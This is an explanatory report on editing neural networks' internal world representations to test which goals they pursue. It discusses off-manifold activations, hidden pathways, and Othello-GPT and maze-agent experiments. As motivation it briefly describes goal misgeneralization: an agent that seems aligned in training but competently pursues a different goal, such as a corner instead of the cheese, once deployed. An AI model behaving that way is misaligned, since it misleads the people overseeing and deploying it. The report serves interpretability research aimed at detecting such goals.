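# Off-manifold edits to a neural network's internal world state in tests of its goals

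## Editing what a network represents about its world

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations, using numbers called weights that training has adjusted. Some of the intermediate numbers it computes represent facts about the situation outside the network, such as where a piece stands on a board or where the reward lies in a maze. To test what goal a trained network pursues, researchers sometimes change these intermediate numbers mid-computation, so that the network's representation of the world differs from the real world. They then check whether its behavior changes as they would expect if it had the supposed goal. This report uses "goal" as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) does, to describe behavior directed at an outcome, without claiming that the network has wishes or experiences.

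Moving the reward in a maze and seeing where the agent goes is easy, but it changes the picture the network receives and everything the network computes from it, so the experimenter cannot tell which internal numbers made the difference. An edit leaves the input alone and changes one internal record. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) add a safety reason for looking for goals inside the network as well as in its behavior, which is that a system can appear aligned with what people want and still competently pursue something else once deployed. However, an edit can put the network into a state that no input would have produced, which makes it hard to know what the resulting behavior is evidence of.

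### One record, changed from A to B

In a simple example, an agent in a maze is a network that receives an image of the maze and outputs one move at a time. The reward is at one of two places, A or B. Each layer of the network takes numbers from earlier layers and computes new ones, called *activations*, which form a vector, or ordered list. One middle layer has only three activations. The first is 1 when the reward is at A, the second is 1 when it is at B, and the third is 1 when the corridor on the right is open. Each is 0 otherwise. With the reward at A and the corridor open, the vector is (1, 0, 1). Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, and a fact is usually spread over many of them.

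An *edit*, also called an intervention, changes this vector while the network runs but leaves the weights unchanged. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes the basic operation as replacing the activation at a chosen layer with a target vector and then running the remaining layers. In the toy maze, the experimenter replaces (1, 0, 1) with (0, 1, 1). The image still shows the reward at A, but every later layer that depends on this vector now receives a record with the reward at B.

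Experimenters have to find a record before they can edit it. They usually use a *probe*, a small classifier trained separately from the network to predict a fact about the world from the network's activations. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In the toy maze, a probe can simply subtract the first entry from the second, with a positive result meaning B and a negative one meaning A. The experimenter has to choose the property in advance, as Belinkov stressed in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), so a probe for the reward's location doesn't show whether the same activations also record something else.

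A *steering vector* is a fixed direction that the experimenter adds to the activations, multiplied by a chosen strength. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the edited vector as h + αv, where h is the original, v the direction and α the strength. The direction v can be the weights of a linear probe, or the average of the activations over inputs of one kind minus the average over inputs of another. In the toy maze, the average with the reward at B minus the average with the reward at A is (−1, 1, 0), provided the corridor is open equally often in both sets. Adding this at strength 1 turns (1, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 1), as intended. Adding it at strength 10 gives (−9, 10, 1), which the probe also reads as B.

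*Patching* takes the new numbers from a real run. The experimenter runs the network on a second maze with the reward at B, records the activations, and inserts them into the run on the first maze. Whole-state patching replaces the entire vector at a site, while a narrower patch replaces only a few entries, or the component along one direction. Whole-state patching also copies everything else the vector encodes about the second maze. If the corridor is closed there, the patch copies that information along with the reward's location.

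### Two real networks

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with 8 layers and vectors of 512 activations. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in lists of moves from Othello games. Othello is played on an 8×8 board, and a player flips the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of the player's own. The network's input was only the lists of moves, written with one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and it was not given the rules or a picture of the board. The larger of its two training sets held 20 million games of random legal moves.

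Langosco and colleagues created the maze agent, and Mini and colleagues later studied its internals. The agent has 3.5 million parameters. It receives a 64×64 color image of a maze containing a mouse and a piece of cheese, and chooses whether to move in one of four directions or stand still. Langosco and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to reward more likely. Training used 100,000 generated mazes and lasted 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. In the version that Mini and colleagues mainly examined, the cheese always lay within the top-right 5×5 squares.

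The word "goal" fits the maze agent better than Othello-GPT. The maze agent could plausibly have learned to head for either the cheese or the top-right corner, since both goals produce nearly the same behavior on the training mazes and reward alone hardly distinguishes them. Othello-GPT has only the thin goal of outputting legal moves, so a test on it checks whether the predicted moves become those that are legal on the edited board. Both tests use the same form of reasoning, which is the source of the problem.

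### The logic of a goal test

A *goal test* starts from a hypothesis such as "this agent heads for the reward". The experimenter changes the recorded place of the reward from A to B, and the hypothesis seems to predict that the agent will now head for B. On its own it predicts no such thing. It does so only when joined to three assumptions:

- the edit took hold, so that the later layers work from a record with the reward at B;
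- the rest of the world state survived, including the walls and the agent's own position;
- the network can still act on what it now represents.

If the agent does not go to B, at least one of the four claims is false, but the failure alone is not enough to conclude that the hypothesis about the goal is false. If each of the other three assumptions held in nine tests out of ten, independently of the others, all three would hold in about 73 percent of tests, so an agent that does head for rewards could fail more than a quarter of the time.

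The choice of B also matters. If the routes to A and B begin with the same step, that step doesn't show which one the agent is heading for. If B lies on the way to the top-right corner, a corner-seeking agent passes the test. Mini and colleagues call the place where the paths to the cheese and the corner split the "decision square", and a single move there can separate the two hypotheses.

An edit can change a probe's reading without changing the network's output, because the later layers may not use the direction the probe found. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes for the birth years of named people to the activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. A plain least-squares probe fitted the years more closely than the alternatives. They then copied the activations' component along that probe's direction from one person's run into another's, and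 compared the decade the model predicted with the birth decade of the person they had copied from. The mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A probe fitted with a penalty on large weights matched the years less well, but the same operation along its direction reduced the error to 7.1. Part of the plain probe's accuracy must be overfitting, because it had 4,096 weights to fit to 8,000 names and they scored it on those same names. However, they found the same pattern in a small transformer for which they could list every possible input up to the length they studied, and overfitting to a sample cannot explain that result.

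Later layers in a transformer can also undo an edit that initially worked, because they draw on earlier positions in the sequence that the edit didn't change. Li and colleagues found that the layer after an edit restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit at every layer from there on.

An edit leaves the rest of the world state unchanged only if nothing else is represented along its direction. Suppose the corridor had been open in 80 percent of the mazes with the reward at B but in only 30 percent of those with the reward at A. The difference of averages is then (−1, 1, 0.5), and adding it gives (0, 1, 1.5), which moves the reward as intended but also changes the corridor's value from 1 to 1.5. If another linear readout has weights u, adding αv changes its value by α times the dot product of u and v, which is zero only when the two directions are perpendicular. An experimenter can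 check this only for facts that have a probe.

The last assumption, that the network can still act, depends on a distinction Langosco and colleagues drew for unedited agents in unfamiliar mazes. An agent may travel competently to the wrong place, which they call goal misgeneralization, or it may lose the ability to do anything sensible, which is a capability failure. An edit can cause a capability failure by itself. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models arrive at the confidence they state in words, calls this worry "generic model disruption", meaning that the output changes because the edit damaged the model. So an agent that walks straight to A after the edit and one that jitters against a wall have both failed the test, but the jittering is much weaker evidence about the goal.

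A success can also be misleading, because the agent may reach B through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but that the edit has switched on. Liu (2026) set out to detect such pathways in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*.

### Possible worlds and natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that all such experiments assume the edited state is realistic for the network. Experimenters often don't test this assumption. "Realistic" can mean two things, which need separate names.

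The *natural states* of a network at a given layer are the activation vectors it produces on inputs of the kind it was trained on. They fill very little of the available space. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that in the language model Gemma 3, pairs of unedited vectors from different trials mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.997, where 1 means the same direction, and mostly differed in length by no more than about a tenth. Some of that closeness probably comes from a large component that all the vectors share. Researchers call the region that natural states occupy a *manifold* because it tends to be thin and curved, like a bent sheet in a much larger room. A vector outside this region is *off-manifold*.

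As the reward moves in small steps along a corridor from A to B, the natural vectors trace out a path. If the path curves, the straight line between its ends leaves it, so a vector halfway along that line may not match any real position of the reward, even the middle of the corridor. *Manifold Steering* compared edits along such straight lines with edits that follow the curve.

The other sense of "realistic" concerns the situation that the vector encodes. The rules of the environment either allow that situation or rule it out. The two distinctions cross:

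| | Activation vector natural | Activation vector off-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded world possible | The vector recorded on a real maze with the reward at B | The reward at B, written in at ten times the usual strength: (−9, 10, 1) |
| Encoded world impossible | The vector from an ordinary maze image that the network misreads, so that the reward seems to lie inside a wall | The reward at A and at B together, (1, 1, 1), in an agent trained on mazes with only one |

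Neither distinction determines the other. A linear readout fixes a single number, so in a layer of 512 activations the vector can change in 511 directions without changing the readout. Many vectors therefore decode to the same possible maze, and most of them are nothing like what the network computes on a real one. The opposite corner of the table, a natural vector that decodes to an impossible state, follows from the definition. A vector is natural because of the input it came from, and networks make mistakes on ordinary inputs. If Othello-GPT misrepresents one square during a legal game, its activations may encode a board that no legal game reaches, but they are still natural.

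The field's terminology can be confusing here. Li and colleagues call their Othello test cases "natural" or "unnatural" depending on whether legal play can reach the board. These labels classify boards, as the rows of the table do. How far the edited activations lie from those that real games produce must be measured separately.

Three faults recur in edited states. An edit has *impossible content* when it represents a situation that the rules exclude, such as an Othello board with one of the four central squares empty, since those squares hold discs throughout the game. It leaves *conflicting copies* when it changes only some of the places where the network stores a fact. Barez and colleagues note that transformers can store one fact in several places. An edit has *excessive strength* when it sets values far beyond those that real inputs produce. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that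 multiplied a feature's value by as much as fifteen. A single careless edit can have all three faults. For example, a network might store the location of a maze's only reward in two copies, both recording A. If an edit writes B into one copy at ten times the normal strength, the later layers receive signals for rewards at both A and B, which the maze doesn't allow, and the signal for B is stronger than any in training.

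## Why edits leave the natural range and how that misleads

An edit can move a network outside its natural states even when every value it writes is one the network has produced on a real input. Grant and colleagues (ICLR 2026) prove this for narrow patches and argue that whether it matters depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. Some departures from the natural states have no effect on the output. Others activate parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and the network can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

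### Mixing two natural states

Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states for one class of input fill a disc with center c and radius r. Two of these states are c + u and c + v, where u and v have length at most r. A narrow patch that takes the first activation from c + u and keeps the second from c + v produces c + (u₁, v₂), whose squared distance from the center is u₁² + v₂². Each term can be as large as r², so the sum can reach 2r², as it does when u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r). Both original states are then on the edge of the disc, but the patched state is outside it, at a distance of r√2 (about 1.41r) from the center.

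That is the worst case. If the experimenter draws both points at random from an evenly filled disc, the mixture has a 1/2 − 4/π² chance, or about 9.5 percent, of falling outside. But natural states tend to lie on something thinner than a filled disc. If they occupy only the rim, a mixture stays on it only when u₁ and v₁ have the same absolute value, so nearly every mixture leaves it.

The general theorem covers any number d of activations. Let M be the set of natural states, and let I₁, …, I_d be the sets of values that each activation takes in M. M is closed under patching if copying any choice of activations from one member into another always gives a member of M. Grant and colleagues prove that M is closed exactly when M = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d, meaning that every combination of individually possible values is a natural state.

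If M is such a product, patching can't leave it. Conversely, suppose M is closed under patching, and let t be any combination of individually possible values. Some natural state has t₁ as its first activation, another has t₂ as its second, and so on. We can start with the first state, patch in t₂ from the second, then t₃ from the third, and so on until we reach t. Every step stays inside M, so t is in M. If M is also convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes, so patching can leave a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box.

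The toy maze from the previous section fails too. Its three activations record whether the reward is at A, whether it is at B and whether the corridor is open. Each is 0 or 1, but only four of the eight combinations occur, because the reward is always at exactly one place. Copying only the second activation from a maze with the reward at B turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1, 1), which represents a maze with two rewards. Copying the first two activations together is safe, provided that each reward location occurs with the corridor both open and closed. The same proof works for blocks of activations, so a patch is safe when every natural setting of the block it copies can occur with every natural setting of the rest. Facts about a world are rarely that independent. In Othello, for example, a single move can flip a whole line of discs, so the color of one square is correlated with the colors of others.

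The theorem guarantees only that some mixture of natural states will be unnatural. It doesn't establish how often this happens or how far outside the natural range the mixture falls, but Grant and colleagues also found departures in practice with all three editing methods they tried. Methods that learn which subspace to edit rotate the coordinates first, but the theorem's condition then applies to the new axes.

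Steering vectors fall outside the theorem, but they have a similar problem. Adding the difference between two groups' average states shifts every state by the same amount. This moves the first group's average onto the second's, but some individual states will land outside the natural range unless the whole shifted group fits inside the second. It won't fit if the two groups vary in different directions.

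### Departures that change nothing

The null-space of a weight matrix W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to any input h doesn't change the output, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any function ψ, such as everything the network does from the edited layer onward. For a set X of states, the *behavioral null-space* contains every v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) at every x in X. An edit may move a state a long way in such a direction without affecting the output.

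They call a departure inside this space harmless to claims about what ψ computes overall. It can still damage a claim about how ψ computes it. In one of their examples, a layer reads four activations and makes its decision from the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄.

Adding (5, 5, 0, 0) changes the contributions of h₁ and h₂ by 5 and −5. These changes cancel and leave y unchanged, so the edit cannot make a claim about the decision wrong, but it does make a claim about the usual size of either contribution wrong.

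The same layer can also produce a misleading success. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are always equal on natural inputs, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect the output. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying just h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y = −1. The output now matches the source's, and an experimenter could easily conclude that h₂ determines the output. But copying h₁ and h₂ together gives (3, 3, 1, 1), which leaves y = 1. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical networks, though it could arise when a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

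Whether a departure is harmless also depends on which states the experimenter includes in X. Suppose later layers use only the sign of some activation. Subtracting 0.5 from it leaves the decision unchanged when its value is 2 but flips the decision when its value is 0.3. The shift is therefore in the behavioral null-space if X contains only the first state, but not if X also contains the second.

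Grant and colleagues point out that no single list of harmless departures can serve every claim. Experimenters sometimes edit inside the null-space on purpose, to check that it really is null. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly distinguishes claims about controlling a model from mechanistic claims, which concern the computation that the unmodified model uses. "Writing in this vector sends the agent to B" is a claim about control, so an unnatural vector is enough to support it if the vector works reliably. A goal test usually aims at a claim about the agent as it normally runs, such as "The agent heads for wherever it represents the reward."

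### A unit that fires only after the edit

Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it undermines the claim under test. Their main worry is the hidden pathway, and they built a very small one by hand. Four activations feed three ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

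The network adds up the three outputs. A positive score means class A and a score of zero means class B. (These letters have nothing to do with the places in the maze.) Each class has two natural states, and the edit is the difference between the class averages:

(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

Adding it to the two class-B states should turn them into class A.

| State | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
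|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of class A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

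Both edited states score above zero, and their scores of 0.5 and 0.25 equal those of the two natural class-A states, so the edit appears to work. But in case 1, units 1 and 2, which detect class A on real inputs, contribute nothing. The whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. The edit pushes the fourth activation to −0.5, a value it never takes naturally, and unit 3 subtracts that activation, so its input rises to 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

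In case 2, by contrast, the input to unit 3 is −0.5, so the unit stays off. The paper doesn't separate the two cases and describes unit 3 as active for the edited states. Unit 1 fires at 0.25, just as it does for a natural class-A state, so checking which ReLU units are on, one of the safeguards that Grant and colleagues suggest, would find nothing unusual. But unit 1 fires for a different reason than usual. The first two activations bring it exactly to its threshold, and the 0.5 left in the fourth activation pushes it over. Among natural states, only those in class B ever have a nonzero fourth activation, so the edited state is classified as A because of a remnant of class B.

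### Projecting the edited state back onto class A

Grant and colleagues also project the edited state onto the *convex hull* of class A, the set of all weighted averages of the class's natural states. With only two such states, the hull is the line segment between them. Projecting the edited state replaces it with the nearest point in the hull, and the score drops to zero. They take this as confirmation that the original effect came from the departure from the natural range rather than from a mechanism that works within the natural states.

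For both edited states, the nearest point in the hull of class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two genuine class-A states. The network gives this point a score of zero (last row of the table) and so assigns it to class B, even though it lies in the hull of class A. Projection therefore reduces the score to zero whichever unit produced it, including in case 2, where the hidden unit never fired. The paper defines a state as divergent if it isn't among the natural states of the intended class, so the midpoint is itself divergent and the projection has replaced one unnatural state with another.

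The failure is narrow because only the exact midpoint between the case 1 and case 2 states scores zero. If the case 1 state has weight t and the case 2 state has weight 1 − t, the score is 0.5t − 0.25 when t is above one half and 0.5 − t when it is below. This narrowness makes projection a worse guide, because a tiny change to the network can reverse its result. If the constant in unit 2 is −0.45 instead of −0.5, all four natural states keep their classes, but the midpoint scores 0.05. Projection then leaves both edited states in class A, so the effect seems to survive. Unit 3 behaves exactly as before, and in case 1 it still supplies 0.5 of the total score of 0.55.

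The hull fails here because of how the network defines its classes. A state is in class B if the inputs to all three units are at or below zero. These conditions together define a convex region, so averages of class-B states stay in class B. A state is in class A if at least one unit has a positive input. That region need not be convex, so an average of class-A states may fall in class B.

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested for this problem in real networks. They sampled pairs of states that a network assigned to the same class, ran ten evenly spaced points between them through the remaining layers, and counted how many the network still assigned to that class. The networks handled general images, sound, text, body movement and images of blood cells. Most classes were approximately convex, and usually more so after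 fine-tuning, but convexity is guaranteed only at the last layer. An average of same-class states is therefore often a fair substitute for a natural state, though the experimenter should test this at the layer in question. The 2023 test would give the toy network a perfect score, because none of the ten evenly spaced points falls on the midpoint.

A more direct test still establishes the claim about case 1. Forcing unit 3 to zero and rerunning the network lowers the edited case 1 state's score from 0.5 to 0, but leaves the scores of the four natural states and the edited case 2 state unchanged. So the decision in case 1 did depend on a unit that natural inputs never use, and the projection result adds no further evidence for this.

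### A change that appears only in another context

An edit can also look correct in every situation the experimenter tries and still change the network's behavior in others. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioral change*. In null-space terms, the edit's departure from the natural range has no effect across some set of contexts but has an effect across a larger set.

To build an example they add a third class, C, and a number v₄ that stands for the context. The new scores are:

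- class A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- class B: 0.25, always
- class C: unit 3 + v₄ − 1

The network answers with the highest-scoring class, and ties go to the earlier letter. In the edited case 1 state, where only unit 3 is active, classes A and B each score 0.25 and class C scores v₄ − 0.5. The network therefore answers A if v₄ is at most 0.75 and C otherwise.

The paper says that context alone would not produce C until v₄ passes 1. C's score on a natural state becomes positive at that point, but C also has to beat class B's constant 0.25. The true threshold is therefore 1.25 for both natural class-B states and for class A in case 1. It is 1.5 for class A in case 2, which scores 0.5. So for every v₄ between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited state gives an answer that no natural state would give. This range is twice as wide as the one in the paper.

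An experimenter who tests this edit at v₄ = 0 and v₄ = 0.5 sees the intended class A both times. The edited case 2 state would pass at any v₄, since its three units have the same outputs as a natural class-A state. For a maze agent, v₄ might be any other feature of the image, such as the size of the maze, so an edit that redirects the agent in twenty small mazes may do something quite different in a large one. Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in varied contexts and reporting any departure outside the null-space, though they acknowledge that covering every context is infeasible.

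### Hidden pathways in language models

Hand-built networks show that hidden pathways are possible. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind interpretability claims, lists "pathway exclusivity" as one of the assumptions patching needs, meaning that the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. This assumption is hard to check in a real network, because nobody knows in advance which successful patches worked through the intended pathway.

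Liu and Chen got around this by planting hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, a planted unit computes ReLU(u·x − b), where x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on the test prompts. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of those prompts, and planting it doesn't change the models' answers. After an edit, switching the planted units off shows whether the answer depended on them. The tasks were grammatical, such as choosing between "he" and "she" after a sentence about a king.

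Edits designed by an optimizer were especially prone to using the planted units. Liu and Chen trained an editing direction to produce the desired answer as often as possible. For the kinds of planted pathway that push individual units outside their normal range, between 81 and 100 percent of the direction's successes on the pronoun task got more than half of their decision margin from the planted pathway. Training that rewards only the desired answer does not favor edits that use the model's own route to it. Researchers dispute how often learned directions behave this way in ordinary networks.

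The results are more reassuring for models without planted units. Liu and Chen measured the share of successful edits in which abnormal activity in later units supplied more than a typical decision margin. For standard methods, such as patching and adding a difference of averages, this share never exceeded 0.8 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, they also barred the optimizer from the direction it would normally find and from the directions of greatest variation. It then seldom succeeded, but around 30 percent of its successes on one task relied on abnormal activity.

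The low figure is reassuring only about the kinds of abnormality the measure can detect. In the models with planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when individual units left their normal range, but at most 2.6 percent when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. It would miss the edited case 2 state in the ReLU example, because the three units have the same outputs as in a natural class-A state. So standard edits to these models probably don't rely much on units far outside their range, but they may still use subtler pathways. The tests also involved short grammatical choices in language models, so they may be weak evidence about a maze agent that acts over many steps.

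### What this does to a goal test

Suppose a positive score in the ReLU network makes an agent turn right. Class-A states record a reward on the right, and class-B states record one on the left. The hypothesis is that the agent turns toward the recorded reward. An experimenter adds the difference of averages to a class-B state, and the agent turns right, as predicted.

Removing units 1 and 2 makes all four natural states score zero, so this part of the agent no longer responds to the recorded reward. But the case 1 edit still scores 0.5 and the agent still turns right, so the test produces a false success. Watching the agent in ordinary mazes might not expose the error, because another part of the network, such as one that steers toward a corner, could be sending the agent to the reward anyway.

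The intact network can produce a false failure just as easily. To leave no remnant of class B, the experimenter could overwrite the left-hand record with the average of the right-hand ones, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), instead of adding the difference of averages. The edited record's score is zero, so the agent doesn't turn, although it turns right for both of the real records that went into the average. The hypothesis about this network is true, but it fails the test because the edited record falls between two real ones.

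A real network can also fail to respond because other components compensate for the edit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) discusses a known case in the language model GPT-2, where the task is to end a sentence with the right one of two names. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, normally supply the name. When researchers disable them, "backup" heads that had shown little effect take over. An experimenter who disabled only the main heads could see little change and wrongly conclude that they hadn't mattered.

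The general point in Vaidyanathan and colleagues is that the effect of changing one component depends on the state of the rest of the network. Write Y(A, B) for an agent's behavior when the image has the reward at A but one internal record has it at B. Let Y be 1 if the agent goes to B and 0 if it doesn't. They define the interaction as

Y(A, A) − Y(A, B) − Y(B, A) + Y(B, B).

It is zero if the later layers are affine over the relevant range, meaning they only multiply by constants and add. For smooth networks, its size is at most the product of how far the component moves, how far everything else moves, and how sharply the later layers curve. A network without such curvature couldn't have hidden pathways either, because a given departure would change the output by the same amount wherever it started.

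Suppose the agent goes to B only when the record and the rest of the network agree on B. Then Y(B, B) = 1, the other three terms are 0, and the interaction is 1. When the maze has the reward at A, writing B into the record changes nothing, so the record looks irrelevant. When the reward is at B, writing A into the record stops the agent from going to B, so the record looks essential. The two experiments test the same record in the same agent, and their effects differ by the interaction.

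## Editing in a world that could not occur

An experimenter can edit a network's internal world state to describe an impossible world, such as an Othello board that no legal game reaches. Networks have performed surprisingly well in some impossible worlds, so impossibility alone is a poor reason to reject such an edit. A more important question is whether the supposed goal still implies a definite action in that world. If it doesn't, no behavior can count as passing or failing the test.

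### What the hypothesis predicts in the edited world

We can treat a goal hypothesis as a rule that takes a world w and returns H(w), the set of actions that serve the goal in that world. In a maze with one piece of cheese, "go to the cheese" usually picks out a single step. With two pieces, the agent could head for the nearer one or the one closer to the top-right corner, and either would count as going to the cheese. If the edit puts the cheese inside a wall, the hypothesis doesn't specify whether the agent would get as close as it can or ignore the cheese.

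It is safer to test the agent in a situation where every reasonable version of the hypothesis predicts the same move than to make the hypothesis more specific. If both pieces of cheese are down the right-hand corridor, every version predicts a right turn. If the experimenter instead tests "go to the nearest cheese", a failure might be evidence only against the "nearest" part, because an agent trained on mazes with one piece was never rewarded for preferring the nearest.

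Othello is much easier in this respect because its rules give a definite set of legal moves on any board, whether or not a real game could reach it. A player may place a disc on an empty square if, in at least one of eight directions, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs leads from that square to one of the player's own. This depends only on the arrangement of discs and whose turn it is.

Chess is an intermediate case, because the rules still work for most pieces but not in every situation. Castling depends on whether the king and rook have moved, which the arrangement of pieces doesn't show. "Legal" also has no settled meaning on a board without a king, because the rules forbid moves that leave the king in check. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes deleting a piece from a chess model's internal board in 5,000 positions.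 After the edit, 92.0 percent of the larger model's moves were legal on the board without the piece, and 85.4 percent were legal on the original board. The figures are close because most moves are legal on both boards, so a single legal move is weak evidence that the edit worked.

The edited world therefore also has to require different behavior from the original. In Othello, a move is legal as long as it captures discs along at least one of eight lines, so breaking one line may not change which moves are legal. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the edits changed the set of legal moves by only 2.12 squares on average.

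*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a test that meets both requirements. The network predicts a taxi's moves between intersections. The experimenters choose two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same destination but require different moves to reach it. The input takes the taxi to X. The experimenters subtract the network's position feature for X and add the one for T, so the hypothesis predicts the move required from T, which the network would not otherwise make. Across 200 such scenes, the network predicted that move in 93.0 percent of cases. It never did so without an edit, and it did so in 8.0 percent of cases when the edit used the features of random intersections. The edited world is possible, since a taxi can be at T, but it contradicts the input.

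### Othello boards that no game reaches

In the best-known test of impossible worlds, Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board to show positions that could not occur in a legal game. They first trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, but a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7 percent. They used the nonlinear probe to design the edits.

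Each test case consisted of a partial game, one square and a new state for that square. Let B′ be the board with that square changed, x the activation vector at the last move in the list, and L the probe's loss, which is large when its reading of x disagrees with B′. The edit repeats the step

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α sets the step size. Each step moves the activations in the direction that most quickly brings the probe's reading closer to B′. Li and colleagues got the best results by starting at layer 4 and repeating the edit at every later layer, because otherwise the network restored the original disc. Starting earlier changed layers that had not yet formed a reliable board. Starting much later left too little computation for the new board to affect the prediction.

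The test used 1,000 cases with boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 with boards that it can't. For an edited board with N legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the network's N highest-ranked moves plus the number of legal moves left out. Without the edit, predictions averaged 2.68 errors per case on the reachable boards, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. On the unreachable boards, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

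The number of predictions equals the number of legal moves, so every illegal move included leaves out a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94 percent of cases had none, and an average of 0.06 means that at least 97 percent had none. The network did slightly better on the unreachable boards, with about 30 wrong predictions in 1,000 cases, against about 60 in 1,000 on the reachable boards. That difference is small, and the two sets contained different boards.

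Li and colleagues call the unreachable set a stringent test because it is "by definition far from anything encountered in the training distribution." That seems too strong, because each edit changed a single square, so an unreachable target could be only one disc away from a position in a real game.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler edit. Linear probes read Othello-GPT's board poorly as black and white, but they were up to 99.6 percent accurate when squares were labelled "mine", "yours" or empty relative to the player about to move. To change a square, they added the probe's direction for the square's new state at every layer, with no gradient steps. They scored the edits as Li and colleagues had, with 1,000 cases in each test.

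| Edit | Errors per case without the edit | Errors per case after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, by gradient steps | 2.723 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, by adding a direction | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, by gradient steps | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Erase a disc, by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc after move 30, by adding a direction | 1.988 | 0.112 |

The erasures are an example of an impossible world, although Nanda and colleagues don't discuss them in this way. Every Othello move adds one disc and no disc ever leaves the board, so the number of discs determines how many moves have been made and, unless someone has passed, whose turn it is. Erasing a disc without changing whose turn it is usually produces a position that could arise only in a game with a pass, which is rare early on. Even so, erasing by adding a direction gave the lowest error in the table.

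The edits also worked in the second half of a game, when the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has a shortcut for crowded boards that doesn't need the color of every disc. The late-game result is reassuring because it means the board record must influence the final prediction even when such a shortcut is available.

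In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) flipped or erased discs in 1,000 held-out games and reported almost no errors, even when they combined several edits. They required each target board to have a changed set of legal moves and no disconnected groups of discs. They call such boards legal, but a board can meet these conditions without being reachable. They also tried every combination of ten edit strengths separately for each test case, and the design suggests that they kept the best combination for each. If so, the results show that a successful edit exists, but not that one could find it without already knowing the answer.

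*MetaOthello* (2026) extends the linear edits to networks trained on several sets of Othello-like rules. A probe trained on one rule set could change the network's internal board under another about as accurately as a probe trained on that other set, even when the two probes were only moderately similar.

### Reachable and unreachable boards compared

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona point out in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (October 2026) that flipping one disc of a real position doesn't guarantee a reachable board. Their edits inherited this problem from Li and colleagues' implementation, so some of the 2022 boards labeled reachable may not have been. Brodjian and colleagues trained new networks, flipped one disc after 20 moves, and searched exhaustively for a legal game that ended in each edited position. Under the standard rules, 441 boards were reachable, 555 weren't, and four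 were left undecided.

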